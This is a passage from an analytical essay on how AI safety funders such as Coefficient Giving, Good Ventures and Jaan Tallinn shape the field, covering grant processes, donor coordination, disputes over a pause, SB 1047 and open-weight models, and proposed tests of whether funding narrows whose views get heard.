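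Safety researchers were also only slightly more likely than ethics researchers to write papers with their own side. Of the co-authorship links involving a safety author, 73.5% went to another safety author, against 68.2% for ethics. Since nobody claims that Moskovitz organises the ethics researchers, a tendency to work with one's own side is poor evidence that a donor is behind it. The study measures who writes papers together, not who agrees on policy, and co-authors are often just colleagues who work nearby.

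### Evidence that the groups act together

Coefficient Giving sees it as part of its work to help start groups that it thinks the field is missing. In 2026 it launched Project Tailwind to find and fund founders of new safety groups, especially people who now work at leading AI companies. It also encourages existing grantees to propose larger budgets. After one such conversation, its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control AI systems.

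A typical grant now requires active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute to interest top mathematicians in AI safety. Requiring so few approvals makes it easier for a small group to steer the field, but it also lets individual grantmakers back ideas their colleagues dislike.

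Coefficient also influences how other donors give. In 2025 its partnerships team was advising more than 20 of them on AI safety. Open Philanthropy had said that the philanthropists it advised each gave "far less" to the issue than it did and were usually interested in only some of its recommendations. Many of its top grantees also wanted only a minority of their income to come from any one source. If a group sets its limit at half, each extra dollar from someone else lets it accept another dollar from Good Ventures. Smaller donors who follow Coefficient's advice can therefore also affect where some of Good Ventures' money goes through their own choices.

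The large funders also talk to one another. According to TNW, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that Coefficient compares notes with the OpenAI Foundation and that the two overlap substantially in the issues they work on. In 2026 Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn both put money into Lightcone Commons, a new fund that evaluates applications the same way as Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. In these examples donors coordinate on who gets grants, but nothing in them commits a recipient to a position on a bill.

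Tallinn comes closest to publishing a political programme. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists his stated priorities, which include certificates for data centres, speed limits, liability laws, committees with a veto, and off-switches. Grant recipients can therefore find out what he wants, but most of his 2025 grants were for general support, so he doesn't seem to require them to campaign for the list.

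Explicit conditions on what a recipient must say are rare in the public evidence. The clearest example is the Frame Fellowship's rule that 60% of a creator's output had to be about AI's effects on society, which set the topic but didn't require a particular opinion. Joint letters are much more common, but their organisers publish them with the signatures.

In online arguments in 2024, several people in the field said that Open Philanthropy avoided groups that might embarrass Moskovitz, and that grantees who seemed likely to say controversial things could expect less money without being told why. Open Philanthropy's staff replied that outsiders usually guess wrong about why it rejects a proposal. They said that it had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it on major questions, and that some of its grantees regularly criticised AI companies.

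The complaints were partly second-hand and speculative, and one of the main critics ran a group that had lost Open Philanthropy's support. However, the critics shared the worry about AI and had no wish to help the movement's political enemies. Nancy Connell had described similar pressure at Johns Hopkins. Even if criticism does not put funding at risk, grantees who believe it does may keep quiet.

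### Splits over a pause and over AI companies

The field's deepest disagreement is about whether to stop building more advanced AI. Campos and Schiff describe one camp that hopes language models will become good enough to do much of the safety research themselves, which gives its members a reason to work with companies such as Anthropic. Another camp thinks this will fail and wants governments to enforce a pause until researchers know how to make advanced AI safe. A long pause would take away the tool the first camp is counting on, but if the second camp is right, the first is helping to build AI that could kill everyone.

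The same dispute affects how people judge the AI companies. Some in the field think OpenAI and Anthropic take the dangers more seriously than their rivals do, while others blame them for speeding up the race. They even disagree about Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics say the money helped OpenAI succeed and so brought dangerous AI closer. Defenders answer that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over safety at OpenAI.

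Advocates of a pause have complained that the large funders won't support them. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US thinks Coefficient turned her group down to protect Anthropic. A refusal can have more ordinary reasons, since foundations can't contribute to political campaigns, as Todd points out, and a funder may doubt that a pause would work. Supporters of strong limits also have a sympathetic donor in Tallinn, whose list includes speed limits and off-switches. But he gives a small fraction of what Coefficient does, so pause campaigners still have far fewer potential funders.

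California's SB 1047 divided organisations that had received money from the same funder. Open Philanthropy had given grants to both the Center for AI Safety, which helped to write the bill, and OpenAI, which opposed it. The OpenAI grant was seven years old by then, and the company had long since found richer backers, so its opposition is weak evidence that a small nonprofit would feel free to disagree with the funder. A few months after the bill's veto, Todd wrote that the centre, the organisation most closely associated with the bill, was "not receiving money from" Open Philanthropy, the funder that critics say directs it.

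Open-weight models create another split. Researchers who study how a model works internally need access to its weights, while people who fear that terrorists will misuse it want fewer copies in circulation. A single organisation may share both interests. OpenAI's founders intended to publish their technology and work with competitors, but later changed their minds, partly because they feared malicious use. The Center for AI Safety once proposed a ban on open models above a fairly low threshold, while other safety researchers were downloading such models for their experiments.

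Open Philanthropy's staff have said that their grantees often disagree and sometimes advocate nearly opposite policies. The record broadly supports this claim. A central planner who wanted one law would not deliberately fund both sides of the argument.

### Choosing who gets a hearing

Such disagreement shows that no funder dictates what everyone says. But a funder can still set the agenda by choosing which of the people who already disagree to pay to work on the subject full-time.

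Suppose that 100 people want to advise Congress on AI, 20 from each of five schools of thought. A funder likes two of the schools and pays for all 40 of their members. The 40 argue with one another at every hearing and say exactly what they believe. A senator who listens to them will think the debate is lively, and it is, but the senator may never meet the other 60. (The funder may have chosen the two best schools. The senator has no way of knowing.)

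According to Todd, something like this did happen. By late 2024, Good Ventures had stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, work on whether AI systems could be sentient, and the rationality community, including MIRI and LessWrong. Todd guessed that many groups in the unfunded categories could reach only about a quarter of the field's philanthropic money. In the grant round he worked on, he estimated that they had to promise 1.5 to 3 times as much good per dollar as other groups to get the same grant.

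His list counts against several of the maps. Critics who trace influence through ideas put MIRI and LessWrong near the centre of effective altruism's influence, but the movement's main funder had stopped funding them. Moskovitz's 2026 contribution to Lightcone Commons suggests the break was not complete, because the organisation that runs LessWrong set up that fund.

The list also supports a fairer conservative complaint than the Bull Moose Project's. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy "may not be a good fit for Good Ventures". It says it recommends such opportunities to other donors, and its staff have blamed the small number of grants on a shortage of good proposals. The shortage may be real, but people are less likely to start a conservative AI safety group if they know the largest funder probably won't support them.

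Researchers could use Good Ventures' withdrawal to test whether its money sets the agenda. They could count how often people from the dropped categories testified, briefed officials or published policy papers before and after losing the money, and compare them with similar groups that had never relied on it. If the dropped groups disappeared from view while officials were still interested in their subjects, the funding had determined who got a hearing. If they found other donors and carried on much as before, its influence was smaller than critics think. If the shared agenda simply reflected agreement among experts, what officials heard would change little, because people would hold the same views whoever paid them.

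Republican-leaning think tanks would be a poor choice for this test because Trump won the presidency at about the time the money went away, which made officials more eager to hear from conservatives. Work on AI sentience or on non-American policy would be a cleaner comparison, though the samples would be small. Researchers could also check whether grantees changed their published positions shortly before a grant came up for renewal, which would be a sign of pressure and not just of selection.

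New funding in 2026 allows a second test. If Coefficient has been narrowing the debate, hearings and policy papers should include a wider range of views as Longview, the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's shareholders start to fund groups that Coefficient turned down. The range will widen much less if the new donors hire the same advisers.
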